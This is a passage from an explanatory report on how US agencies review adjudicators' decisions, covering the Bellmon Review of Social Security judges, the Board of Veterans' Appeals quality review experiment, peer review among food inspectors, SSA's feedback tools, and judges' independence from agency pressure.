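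The model leaves out judges' desire to be right, and most claims are probably too clear for the threshold to matter. Reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions, and new evidence can lead them to reverse a denial that was correct when made. A judge can lower g by explaining grants more fully, without denying anyone. Judges also respond to the effort a decision takes, and the short preprinted form for grants encouraged them to grant claims.

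The model also treats all corrections as equally unwelcome, whereas the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York thought some were more unwelcome than others. Every judge has losing parties who appeal, and a judge learns little from an appeal beyond the claimant's persistence or access to a lawyer. A judge learns more when their employer selects their grants for review because there are so many of them.

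There is some evidence that review made state examiners stricter. They approved about 40 per cent of initial Disability Insurance claims for most of the 1970s but only 33 per cent in 1980, and their approvals at reconsideration fell from 33 per cent in 1975 to 15 per cent. The Social Security Administration found no change in the rules or the claimants that seemed to explain the declines. Its 1982 report to Congress suggested that tighter management, including "greatly strengthened quality control", was the likely cause, but acknowledged that the agency could not prove this. The changes also included clearer instructions and more documentation, so the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to review.

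### The Bellmon Review

As state agencies became stricter, the share of claims reaching judges that they granted rose from 47 per cent in 1977 to 58 per cent in 1980. Senator Henry Bellmon wanted a check on this. He complained that some judges had become known as "easy" and others as "hanging" judges, and that a claimant's chances depended on which kind they got. The Appeals Council had reviewed every judge's decision until the mid-1970s, when a growing caseload ended the practice.

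Bellmon's amendment, which became law in June 1980, required the agency to review judges' decisions on its own motion and to report to Congress by January 1982. It referred to "decisions" without mentioning grants or high-granting judges, though Bellmon's written statement had been about both.

The agency began its reviews in October 1981. It chose 106 judges, about 13 per cent of the total, because they granted at least 70 per cent of their cases, and it reviewed only their grants. It also selected whole hearing offices with grant rates of 74 per cent or more, but soon stopped doing so. The main account of what followed is the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), the judges' association's challenge to the programme.

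Louis Hays, the official in charge of hearings, said the review left out denials because claimants already appealed many of them, the agency had limited staff, and its 1982 study had found more errors in the grants of high-granting judges. But an agency working group had advised in August 1980 that the review should include some denials to avoid biased decisions. The agency's lawyers later warned Hays that singling out high-granting judges carried some legal risk and also suggested reviewing some denials, but he disagreed.

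The agency sorted the judges under review into four groups by their own-motion rate, meaning how often the Appeals Council acted to correct a judge's grants. It reviewed 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of a judge's grants, depending on the group. In April 1982 it expanded the programme to about 15 per cent of all Disability Insurance grants by judges, adding a national random sample, the grants of newly hired judges, and grants that other agency staff had questioned. The individually selected judges still supplied 63 per cent of the cases.

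A judge at first needed an own-motion rate of 5 per cent for three months in a row to get off the list. Agency staff told Hays that this figure was "unrealistic, essentially arbitrary ... and possibly inequitable", and no judge ever met it. The programme-wide own-motion rate was 18.1 per cent in fiscal year 1982. Even in 1985, when the agency was sampling grants at random, the Council reversed or remanded about 9 per cent of them. A judge with a true rate of 9 per cent and 20 grants under review each month would have had only about a one in eleven chance of passing in any given three months. The agency later released judges whose rates were close to the random sample's, but did not announce the change to judges generally.

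The agency also began choosing judges by their own-motion rates instead of their grant rates. The 1984 ruling dates this change to April 1982, the Department's comments to December 1982, and the New York court to March 1983. The new method was fairer because it selected judges whose grants the Council had found fault with. But because the own-motion rate counted only grants, wrongful denials did not raise it, and a judge could lower it by refusing doubtful claims.

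In mid-1983 the agency began reviewing some denials that claimants had not appealed. It chose judges whose denials the Council often agreed to review at claimants' request. Hays told only those judges about the reviews, partly because he expected the subject to come up in litigation.

A plan to counsel judges caused more alarm than the reviews. Hays described it to all judges in September 1982. A regional chief judge would discuss the Council's findings with each selected judge, and extra training might follow. If the judge's work still did not improve, the agency would consider "other steps". Judges understandably took this to mean disciplinary charges and possible dismissal. Hays denied that he intended this, though the notes of an internal meeting had included formal action as a possibility. The agency never held a counselling session under the plan.

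### The Fort Smith hearing office

The hearing office in Fort Smith, Arkansas, granted about 90 per cent of its cases. The office in Little Rock received claims from the same state agency and granted far fewer. A deputy chief judge went to Fort Smith in December 1980 to ask why. Two judges there, Jerry Thomasson and Francis Mayhue, suggested that the Appeals Council review all their decisions. Many of the decisions they submitted did not make clear what the judges had considered. Headquarters staff rewrote some as examples, without changing the results.

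From August 1981, in a programme separate from the Bellmon Review, the Council reviewed every decision from the office and found serious problems. The agency brought Thomasson and Mayhue to its headquarters for training. Both later testified that a trainer told them they could escape scrutiny only by lowering their grant rates to the national average of 45 to 55 per cent. The trainer testified that he had only answered a question about the average, and that Thomasson had said he did not read the regulations.

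The court concluded that the agency's real concern was the quality of Thomasson's decisions, not his grant rate. The high rate had some value as a warning, since it had led reviewers to an office with real problems, but it was a poor guide to what each judge needed. A third judge, David Hubbard, generally seemed to understand the rules and was left out of the training, and Mayhue's decisions improved markedly. The agency still put both Hubbard and Mayhue on the Bellmon Review.

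### The ruling in the judges' lawsuit

The Association of Administrative Law Judges sued in January 1983, arguing that the review was an attempt to make judges grant fewer claims and so violated their decisional independence under the Administrative Procedure Act. Some of its best evidence came from the agency's files. Hays had called a fall in grant rates "good news", and his performance plan listed lower grant rates as an objective. Progress reports on the review tracked the selected judges' grant rates without mentioning quality. Hays replied that he wanted better decisions and expected lower grant rates only as a consequence.

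The agency stopped selecting individual judges for review in June 1984, before the court ruled. The official who had replaced Hays wrote that the review had largely achieved its purpose because the selected judges' own-motion rates had moved closer to the random sample's. This is weak evidence that decisions improved, since judges chosen for unusually high rates will tend to have lower ones later even if nothing changes. Judges who began refusing deserving but doubtful claims would also have lowered their rates.

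In September 1984 the federal district judge Joyce Hens Green ruled for the agency. She held that the agency's judges have limited independence. They must follow its policy, the Appeals Council may correct them, and the agency may keep records of how often the Council does so. She considered the early practice of choosing judges for review by grant rate "of dubious legality", because Congress had not directed it and it took no account of how often a judge's grants were wrong. Choosing them by own-motion rate did fit the stated aim of accuracy.

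Green also found that the agency had remained so preoccupied with grant rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to grant fewer claims. She had no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in, but wrote that, as a matter of common sense, the pressure "may have influenced some outcomes" in close cases. She thought the agency had violated the spirit of the Act, though not any specific provision. She ordered no remedy because the agency had already changed course.

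This finding matches the incentive model but rests on inference. Judges' grant rate fell from 61.8 per cent in fiscal year 1981 to 54.5 per cent in 1983, and was back at 61.5 per cent by 1986. GAO could not say whether the review was responsible, since the law and the economy were also changing. The selected judges can't have caused the whole fall by themselves, because if they heard 13 per cent of the cases, their grant rate would have had to drop by about 56 percentage points. Either judges who were not on the list also became stricter, or most of the fall had other causes. In an early draft, GAO cited eight judges who believed that some colleagues had granted less to stay off the list. The Department objected, fairly, that these judges were guessing about other people.

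Some claimants did better in court than the judges had. *W.C. v. Otis R. Bowen* (1987) concerned a class of people who had lost their grants under the Bellmon Review. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided that the standards for choosing which judges to review were a binding rule, so the agency should have sought public comment before adopting them. Koch and Koplow report that the court ordered benefits restored to claimants who had lost a selected judge's grant under the review.

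### Following the courts and being marked wrong

The value of an own-motion rate depends on what the Council counts as an error. At the time, the agency followed Supreme Court decisions but followed lower federal courts' rulings only when it chose to adopt them, arguing that this kept the rules the same across the country. Yet the judges' job description told them to take federal court decisions into account.

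Suppose the federal appeals court for Carl's region requires judges to give great weight to his doctor's two-hour limit on standing, and the agency disagrees. If the judge follows the court and grants the claim, the Council may record an error. If the judge follows the agency and denies it, Carl would have to sue to get the court's rule applied. The judges' association argued that own-motion rates were too high because they included grants that a court would have upheld. Green doubted that the policy was legal, but found no evidence that it had led any judge to deny benefits that the agency should have paid.

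According to GAO, the Council reversed 231 grants in the random sample for fiscal year 1985, and 136 of the claimants sued. The courts upheld the Council in 12 cases, reversed it in 59 and sent 64 back, with one still pending in 1989. Of the 231 claimants, 115 won benefits on their original claim after going to court.

The courts themselves awarded benefits in 62 of the cases the Council had reversed, so an own-motion rate that counted every reversal as the judge's error was probably too high. But the figures don't establish that half of the Council's reversals were mistakes. Claimants with strong cases were probably more likely to sue, and the Department pointed out that claimants who win after a remand often do so on new evidence. The figures also don't show how many of the disputes involved court rulings that the agency had rejected.

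The agency began to change the policy in 1985. An interim procedure let a judge apply a court's rule, but only in a recommended decision. The Appeals Council then had to consider that decision, which could take up to six months. The New York court thought the revised policy was probably still unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice, by November 1985 a departmental task force was comparing appeals court decisions with agency policy and drafting instructions on how to respond to each conflict.

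### Random samples after 1984

After June 1984 the agency relied mainly on a national random sample, usually 5 to 6 per cent of judges' grants, which removed the pressure on particular judges. For practical reasons the sample came to cover only Disability Insurance claimants under 59 who were not also claiming Supplemental Security Income. From July 1984 the agency also sampled denials that claimants had not appealed, and by May 1985 it had considered about 2.5 per cent of them. It still checked far more grants than denials. If claimants left half of all denials unappealed, the 2.5 per cent rate would come to roughly 1,000 denials a year, compared with 5,860 grants in fiscal year 1985.

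GAO followed those 5,860 grants through later appeals and new applications:

| Outcome by January 1989 | Number of claimants |
|---|---|
| Council left the grant unchanged | 5,331 |
| Council reversed or remanded, benefits later granted | 434 |
| Council reversed or remanded, benefits denied | 92 |
| Appeal still pending | 3 |

The review kept 1.6 per cent of the claimants off the benefit rolls. Most of the others waited about another month. Those who eventually got benefits after the Council reversed or remanded their grants waited roughly 10 to 43 months longer. Many also paid more in legal fees, because their lawyers took a quarter of the accumulated back pay. In 1988 Congress required the agency to start paying interim benefits if the Council took more than 110 days.

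The review cost the agency an estimated $2.4 million and saved about $6.2 million in lifetime benefits. In a draft report titled "Bellmon Reviews Serve Little Purpose, Delay Some Benefits", GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the agency pay claimants first and review the grants afterwards. GAO dropped the suggestion when it recalculated the savings and found they were larger.

GAO limited its criticism to how the programme worked as quality assurance. The agency had promised in 1982 to use the combined results to advise all judges on where their decisions needed to improve. By the time of GAO's study, staff were still submitting their findings, but nobody evaluated or summarised them. After the lawsuit the agency had restricted who could see individual judges' results, and in 1986 it stopped reporting them. A judge heard about a problem only if the Council reversed or remanded one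 of that judge's cases.

That was a serious waste of a random sample. The sample could never do much to correct individual decisions. If the year's other 104,000 or so grants resembled the reviewed ones, about 1,600 more of them would have ended in a denial had the Council reviewed them.

The Department told GAO that it wanted to choose future cases by features that made an error likely, rather than by who had decided them. But interest in judges' grant rates returned in June 2011, when members of a House subcommittee asked the agency's inspector general to examine how well the agency could review judges with unusual rates. The request led to *SSA's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions*.

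## What reviewers' feedback and peer review change

The random samples that followed the Bellmon Review had little effect on judges' work because nobody passed on the overall findings. In the Board of Veterans' Appeals' programme, by contrast, reviewers sent their findings to the person responsible while the decision was still a draft.

The Board hears veterans' appeals of Department of Veterans Affairs decisions, mostly about disability compensation. During the period described here, about 90 veterans law judges decided its cases, and staff attorneys helped write the decisions. A veteran who loses can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims (the veterans court), which is independent of the department.

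### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board began its quality review programme in 1998 to measure the accuracy of its decisions and reduce the number that the veterans court sent back. A team of experienced full-time attorneys checked randomly selected drafts for legal errors. When the team found one, it sent the veterans law judge a memorandum suggesting a correction.

The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). They obtained internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board sent 5 to 10 per cent of drafts for review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded their cases.

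Small sample size is unlikely to explain the study's failure to find an effect. At a 5 per cent review rate, the reviewers would have seen about 30,000 drafts. If veterans appealed 8 per cent of decisions, roughly the recent rate, the margin of error for the difference in appeal rates would be about 0.3 percentage points. About 2,400 of the reviewed decisions would have gone to the court, giving a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points for the difference in remand rates.

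The programme had limited room to improve those rates, however, because the reviewers found no error in more than nine drafts out of ten. Suppose veterans appealed 100 reviewed decisions, the team had flagged seven of them, and the court would normally have sent back three-quarters. Even if every memorandum had fixed the problem, remands would have fallen only from about 75 to 70. The data would have shown a fall of that size, and probably one half as large. But the experiment tested the programme as the Board ran it, so it doesn't show what stricter reviewers could have achieved.

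The comparison would also miss any benefit both groups shared. A veterans law judge who learns from a memorandum may avoid the same mistake in later cases, whether or not the team reviews them. Knowing that any draft might be picked could also make people more careful. There is little sign that such effects were large. In fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the veterans court still sent back, wholly or partly, more than 80 per cent of the cases veterans appealed, according to *VA Disability Benefits*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Curda, 2023).

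### An accuracy rate of 94 per cent

The Board told Congress and the public for more than a decade that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). But when veterans appealed decisions in which the reviewers had found no errors, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

These figures could both be true, because the first covers all decisions and the second only those that veterans appealed. If veterans appeal 8 per cent of decisions and the court returns three-quarters of those, it finds fault with 6 per cent of the total. An accuracy rate of 94 per cent would then be right if nearly all the unappealed decisions were sound.

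Ho, Marcus and Ray note in their report for the Administrative Conference that the Board's reviewers found errors about as often in decisions that veterans did not appeal as in decisions generally. By the reviewers' standard, then, unappealed decisions were probably no better than average.

Ho and Marcus give a more telling comparison, in which reviewers and the veterans court assessed the same decisions, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article republished by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). The reviewers found a defective explanation only one-sixth as often as the court did. Veterans' choices about which cases to appeal can't account for that difference, so either the reviewers were lenient or the court was severe.

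The Board argues that the court's remands are a poor measure of quality. Most come from agreements between the two sides' lawyers, which the court's clerk approves without a judge examining the case. The remands often concern whether the Board gave adequate "reasons or bases" for its findings, a term the statute does not define. The law may also have changed since the Board's decision. The Board adds that the court fully reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals.

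These are good reasons not to treat the remand rate as the share of veterans wrongly refused benefits, but they don't show that the Board's accuracy rate was reliable. The department's lawyers have to consent to the agreements, and court officials told Curda's team that these generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information. And the programme's stated purpose was to reduce remands, so by that standard a reviewer who passed a decision that the court was likely to return had missed something, even if the court was too demanding.

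### How a performance measure worked against correction

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the programme probably failed because of its design, which used the same reviews both to correct decisions and to produce a performance figure. Under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, federal agencies must report measures of their performance, and every error a reviewer recorded lowered the Board's published rate. If reviewers had become better at finding errors, the Board would have appeared to be getting worse.

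The Board's annual report for 2002 described a standard based on the courts, under which reviewers counted errors that would decide the outcome on appeal. Ho said on a panel organised by the Administrative Conference (ACUS), transcribed in *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), that the two aims led the reviewers' standard to evolve into one quite different from an appeals court's. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* and conclude that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

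That conclusion concerns motives and rests on interviews and internal documents, so it is less certain than the experimental result. Reviewers could also have become lenient out of respect for the discretion of veterans law judges, without any thought of Congress. But the department's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate as early as 2010 because so many cases were coming back from the court.

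One of the researchers, David Ames, used to run the Board's Office of Quality Review. He had designed a pilot for the programme's replacement, which gave him some stake in the argument, but he was also criticising work he had supervised himself. He told Stanford News that some of the Board's most talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

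### GAO's audit and the Board's response

By the time GAO audited the programme, the Board had given the work to an Office of Assessment and Improvement, which reviewed about 300 randomly selected drafts a month. According to Curda, a reviewer who found a possible error took it to a meeting, and it was recorded only if most of the office's attorneys and its chief agreed that it was "undebatable". The veterans law judge then received a memorandum but could ignore it.

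The reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked in fiscal year 2022 under the new appeals system Congress had created. That gave an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent, against the Board's target of 92. If an attorney argued that a decision was poorly explained and most colleagues thought the point debatable, the decision counted as accurate. The veterans court could still send it back for that reason, and inadequate explanations accounted for about three-quarters of the remand reasons the Board recorded.

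GAO also found that the Board could not fully support its published rates. One official calculated them, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error counts for 2019 and 2020, and when staff reconstructed them from old memoranda and emails, the results did not match the rates it had given GAO.

The Board did not track whether veterans law judges corrected the errors in their drafts, so it had little idea whether its feedback worked. Decisions on matters outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20 per cent of all recorded errors in 2020 and 2021 to 4 per cent in 2022, and officials did not know why. If training was responsible, the Board had missed a chance to repeat that success elsewhere. The most common error, at 31 per cent, was sending a case back to the department unnecessarily. Officials suspected that some judges were still following the rules of the old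 appeals system, but they had not formally studied the cause.

GAO held discussion groups with randomly chosen attorneys and veterans law judges. Most found the memoranda, monthly error digests and training helpful. Some preferred their colleagues' unofficial blog on new court decisions because it could be quicker and more detailed than the official notices. The groups were too small to represent the whole staff.

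The Board has since fixed its record-keeping. A written procedure from December 2024 requires a second official to certify the calculation, according to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks the Board's response. The Board now calls the result a "quality assurance rate". Veterans law judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and by July 2025 officials reported a high rate of compliance. The Board also sends judges monthly reports on their remanded cases.

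The Board had not finished a plan to study the causes of errors and remands by March 2025, when GAO last updated that item. The Board also rejected GAO's advice to look for ways to study consistency, saying it would be inappropriate to force independent veterans law judges to agree. GAO replied that a study would not force anyone to change a decision and could show where people had misunderstood the law. In 2002, GAO had first asked the department for a way to assess consistency.

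The new compliance rate measures what veterans law judges say they will do with the memoranda. To find out whether the memoranda improve decisions, the Board could repeat the 2019 comparison, since it still picks drafts at random. One year of data would not be enough, because with about 3,600 reviewed drafts and an appeal rate of 8 per cent, only about 290 would reach the court, giving a margin of error of 5 points. Five years of data would reduce the margin to a little over 2 points.

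### Peer review among food inspectors

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial of a different kind of review, which had more encouraging results. The health department for Seattle and King County, in Washington State, randomly assigned half of its food-safety inspectors to a peer review programme lasting about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited the same establishment together, scored it separately, and then discussed where they differed. The department used their disagreements to choose topics for weekly training sessions and to write clearer guidance.

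The paired inspectors disagreed 60 per cent of the time, although they had seen identical conditions. To measure the programme's effect, Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups had carried out alone. The peer review group recorded 17 to 19 per cent more violations than the other group, and the differences between its inspectors appeared to shrink.

Ho, Marcus and Ray cite the trial as evidence that peer review improves both accuracy and consistency. The accuracy claim holds only if the extra violations were real. That is plausible, since a hurried inspector is more likely to overlook a problem than to invent one. But inspectors may also become stricter than the rules require after colleagues have watched them work. The trial also can't separate the effect of the joint visits from that of the training sessions and new guidance.

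Benefit agencies could copy the method cheaply on a small scale. Two examiners could read Carl's file, rate his capacity separately and then compare their reasons. One might point out that a year of treatment notes, which the other had skimmed, supports his doctor's two-hour limit on standing. Restaurant inspectors who disagree about a refrigerator's temperature can measure it again, but the examiners can't determine how long Carl can stand by rereading the file, so they might persuade each other of the wrong answer. Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that colleagues can settle on a mistaken reading of policy and then approve each other's errors.

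Peer review also takes time away from deciding cases. Some regional offices of the Merit Systems Protection Board still have their administrative judges comment on each other's drafts. One official said it helped to feel that a decision belonged to the office and was not "just yours". This comment is a reason to expect staff to accept peer review, but it is not evidence that decisions improved.

The contrast between the food inspectors' and veterans' programmes may be partly due to how each used the disagreements or errors it found. In King County, a disagreement gave staff something useful to discuss, whereas at the Board of Veterans' Appeals a recorded error lowered a published score. This explanation is a guess, because the programmes differed in many other ways, including the work itself.

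### Social Security's coded feedback

A remand is itself a form of feedback, and sometimes it changes how people decide. Melissa Wasserman, a law professor who spoke on the same panel as Ho, described research on patent examiners in *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs*. Examiners with unusually high or low grant rates tended to move towards the median after an appeal board reversed them. The change was larger after a reversed refusal than after a reversed grant. Wasserman put this down partly to timing, since applicants appeal refusals at once, while a challenge to a grant may come four to eight years later. (Some extreme examiners would presumably have moved towards the median anyway.)

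Social Security's experience was less encouraging. By the early 2000s the agency had found that the Appeals Council kept sending cases back to judges for much the same reasons, and the remands had not changed judges' behaviour much. Gerald Ray, then a senior official in the Council's operation, helped build a system to make better use of the remands. Ray and Lubbers presented the system as a success in their article, and Ho, Marcus and Ray describe how it works.

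The Council first mapped the issues that a judge must consider in about 2,000 types of decision. It then listed the reasons for remands, identified 156 types of error, and grouped them under ten headings that follow the steps of the disability test. Each type has a number so that staff can record it consistently. Similar records could have helped the Board of Veterans' Appeals. GAO noted in 2002 that the Board did not record the medical issues involved in the errors its reviewers found.

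Suppose a judge denies Carl's claim without discussing his doctor's two-hour limit, and the Council sends the case back. Staff record the code for that error. How MI Doing, a program introduced in 2011, then shows the judge that the case came back and why, and links to training on that error. It also lets judges compare the share of their decisions that the Council agreed with to the figures for their office, region and country.

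The agency can also combine the codes in tables it calls heat maps, which show how often each error occurs by office or judge. If the same error appears across the country, the instructions may be unclear. The agency has used these results to propose changes to its rules. If the error is common for only one judge, the Council may carry out a focused review, in which a team closely reads some of that judge's decisions to look for the cause.

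A focused review is targeted, like the early Bellmon Review, but it responds to remand patterns and other anomalies in the data, and the team reads decisions that have already taken effect. The judge may feel watched, but the review does not delay or cancel anyone's benefits.

Judges can also challenge the reviewers through the Appeals Council Feedback Initiative. A judge who thinks a remand was mistaken can raise it with the Council member who ordered it. If they still disagree, a panel of two managers from each side discusses the case. When the judge's objection succeeds, the agency reflects that in the judge's quality statistics. This gives judges a reason to take part, and the process can reveal Council errors that the agency would otherwise have recorded as the judge's.

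The newest part of the system checks decisions before they are finished. A judge or decision writer uploads a draft to a program called Insight, which looks for about 30 possible problems. Some checks are simple, such as whether a cited regulation exists, while others look for contradictions. If a draft described Carl as able to stand for only two hours a day but still able to work as a shop assistant, the program might flag the conflict. As described in 2021, Insight read only the draft and not the medical file, so it would not have detected that a judge had left out the doctor's letter.

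Nobody has tested Insight as rigorously as the veterans' programme. The agency found that adopting Insight was associated with faster processing and fewer errors. Ho, Marcus and Ray cite this finding from *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022). But the people who chose to use the program may already have been more careful, or other reforms may have improved decisions over the same period. In 2019 the agency's inspector general recommended that it develop ways to measure Insight's effect. Introducing the program in some randomly chosen hearing offices before others would have provided a fair comparison.

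Much of the praise for the system also comes from the same few people. Ray helped to run it and co-wrote the article with Lubbers, the report with Ho and Marcus, and the chapter with Glaze. When GAO recommended heat maps to the Board of Veterans' Appeals as an example, it relied on that report and on an interview with the co-author who had led the work, evidently Ray. His account of how the tools operate is probably reliable, since few people knew them better, but it is weaker evidence that they made decisions more accurate. Ames was an insider too, but a randomised comparison supported his conclusion.

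### The Administrative Conference's recommendations

The Administrative Conference first gave agencies formal advice on quality assurance in June 1973, in Recommendation 73-3, which called for statistical systems to check that decisions on benefit and compensation claims were accurate, timely and fair. In the supporting report, Mashaw gave a reason for sampling besides its lower cost. An agency that checks every decision can correct each mistake and feel little pressure to look for the cause. An agency that checks only a sample knows that similar errors remain in the other files, and it can address them only by changing how people decide claims.

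Recommendation 2021-10 extends the advice to all kinds of agency decisions. The Conference adopted it in December 2021 after receiving the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. Its 23 paragraphs are not binding. The table lists its main points with the evidence for them.

| Advice to agencies | Basis |
|---|---|
| Do not rely on appeal results alone to judge quality | Strong: Board reviewers found errors about as often in unappealed decisions |
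| Consider review before decisions take effect | Mixed: management research favours early feedback, but the Board's review of drafts had no measurable effect |
| Consider peer review | Moderate: one randomised trial, in food inspection |
| Combine random samples with targeted review | Statistical reasoning, supported by experience at several agencies |
| Give feedback within a reasonable time, including on good work | Some evidence on speed from patent examiners; experience for the rest |
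| Record who worked on each case, the issues, and the results of any appeal | Experience at Social Security; the Board experiment also needed such records |
| Consider AI tools that support reviewers without replacing their judgment | Experience at Social Security, without a controlled test |
| Check periodically whether the system achieves its goals | Strong: the Board ran its programme for years without finding that it had no measurable effect on appeals or remands |

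The advice that reviewers need expertise, enough time, and protection from the people whose work they check is based on experience. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that expertise and independence are hard to combine. Outsiders are freer to criticise but know the work less well, while insiders may be reviewing friends or future bosses. The Board's reviewers were expert insiders who proved lenient, which fits this concern, but one programme can't show that outsiders would have done better.

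The recommendation also says that agencies should review the work of everyone with an important role in a case, including the staff who gather evidence, interpret at hearings or draft decisions. If a decision writer left the doctor's letter out of Carl's decision, a memorandum sent only to the judge may never reach the writer. No study has measured how much this wider feedback helps, but the case for it follows fairly directly from how agencies divide the work.

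The Conference recommends that agencies put their review standards online and consider releasing case data without personal details. Ho, Marcus and Ray wanted the data to show which decisions the reviewers had checked and what they had found. This would have let an outsider compare the Board's accuracy rate with the court's remands years before researchers obtained the internal records. The Conference left out this detail, as well as their advice to keep the standard equally strict over time and to test whether different reviewers apply it in the same way. The omission about strictness seems the most regrettable, because the standard in the veterans' programme had already weakened without anyone formally changing it.

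Finally, the recommendation says that agencies should not use review findings in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters. Federal law already forbids agencies to rate administrative law judges' job performance or pay them bonuses. Other decision-makers have less protection. The Board considers the veterans court's decisions when it evaluates its veterans law judges, and the Merit Systems Protection Board includes the quality of decisions in its administrative judges' appraisals. None of the studies compared feedback that can affect someone's career with feedback that can't, so the case for this limit rests largely on experience such as the judges' reaction to the Bellmon Review.

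## Judges' independence and production targets

The Social Security Administration both employs its judges and pays the benefits they award, so federal law limits how it can act on what it learns about them. Congress created the judges' position in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 so that they could decide cases without agency pressure over the result.

Judges have qualified decisional independence, according to a 2021 GAO review of their productivity. This means they decide each case themselves but must follow the agency's policies and procedures.

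### What the law protects and what it leaves to managers

The agency can't give judges performance ratings or bonuses, so a manager can't use either to reward a low grant rate. The agency must also assign cases in rotation as far as practicable, which stops managers from steering a claim to a judge who will probably deny it. Staff who investigate or prosecute cases can't supervise judges. The agency must persuade the Merit Systems Protection Board at a hearing that it has good cause before it can remove, suspend or demote a judge or cut a judge's pay.

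The agency keeps control of policy and the final decision, and its managers run the hearing offices. If Carl's judge finds him fit only for sedentary work, no manager can order a different finding. But a manager can order the judge, in a written directive, to sign a decision that has been waiting for six weeks. If the judge refuses, the agency can bring a disciplinary case before the Board.

Simon Nash, a judge in Buffalo, New York, tested this boundary in court and on appeal by challenging reforms that the agency introduced in the 1970s to reduce a large backlog. He alleged that officials outside the normal appeal process were reviewing judges' work and telling judges how to conduct hearings and how much evidence to collect. He also complained of monthly production quotas and a quality assurance programme that treated an average grant rate of about 50 per cent as acceptable.

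In *Nash v. Califano* (1980), a federal appeals court decided only that Nash, an agency judge, could sue, because the law gave judges a personal right to decisional independence. The agency won at trial, and the appeals court upheld that result in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989). The appeals court allowed the agency to review judges' work as long as reviewers didn't interfere with undecided cases. It also accepted reasonable production goals, as distinct from fixed quotas, partly out of fairness to waiting claimants. Coercing judges into denying more claims would have infringed their independence, but the trial court had found no such coercion.

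Whether a production target is a goal or a quota depends on what happens to a judge who misses it. As early as 1981, GAO's *Social Security Administration Policies for Managing Its Administrative Law Judges* reported that judges generally thought SSA's productivity measures violated the law on performance ratings.

### Removal protection since 2025

The statute still requires good cause to remove a judge, but in February 2025 the Department of Justice told Congress that it would no longer defend that requirement in court. The agency needs the Board's agreement to remove a judge, and the statute lets the President remove the Board's members only for cause. The Department argues that these two layers of protection conflict with Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President.

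The administration also dismissed members of independent agencies without cause, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

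Chief Justice John Roberts avoided applying the ruling to other officials. He noted that the case did not concern the tenure of judges in courts outside the ordinary federal judiciary, according to HR Dive, a trade publication. Social Security's judges work inside an agency, so it is unclear whether that reservation covers them.

The ruling could weaken the judges' protection indirectly. If it extends to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the President could dismiss the board members who decide whether there is good cause to remove a judge. That would also weaken the Department's constitutional argument, because only one of the two layers of protection would be left.

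The closest pending case concerns immigration judges, who work for the Department of Justice and lack the special protection of administrative law judges. The Board ruled that the President could remove two of them at will. In June 2026 the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed to review that ruling, Law360 reported in *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*. In *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, CBS News expected the court to consider the case in the autumn.

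Lower courts have resisted the Article II argument. In October, federal district judge Jesse Furman wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026). In December, a federal judge let an immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026).

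None of these rulings settles the position of Social Security's judges. The judges still have the protection in law, but one who relied on it now would face a government that considers it unconstitutional.

### How much control managers should have

The first argument for managerial control is equal treatment. When two judges in one office grant 89 and 19 per cent of similar claims, their independence denies some claimants a fair chance. Another argument is that Congress and the officials who answer to it set disability policy, and voters cannot hold a single judge to account for an unusual reading of it. Managers must also consider the claimants still waiting, who numbered more than a million in fiscal year 2016.

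Managers can make judges agree with one another without making their decisions correct. The agency is not neutral either, because Congress presses it over both spending and delay. During the Bellmon Review, it demanded consistency mainly from judges who granted many claims.

Independence matters most to someone in Carl's position, who has no power over the agency and needs a judge who will not suffer for approving his claim. The court in the Bellmon case recognised that judges can feel pressure over results without receiving an order. But a judge who is independent of the agency can still act from habit or prejudice, and a claimant assigned to a harsh judge gains nothing from that judge's independence.

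Whether control over judges threatens their independence depends largely on the means used. A clearer rule on evaluating pain applies to every judge, and a claimant can read it and challenge it in court. A private conversation about one judge's grant rate has neither advantage. Production targets are harder to classify because they apply to every judge and do not explicitly favor grants or denials, but may still affect outcomes.

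### The target of 500 to 700 decisions

In October 2007 the agency's chief judge asked every judge to issue 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year, a total that includes dismissals. The request was one of 38 measures to reduce the backlog. In 1958 the agency expected each hearing examiner to decide ten cases a month, or 120 a year, and nearly half of them failed to do so, according to Ray and Lubbers.

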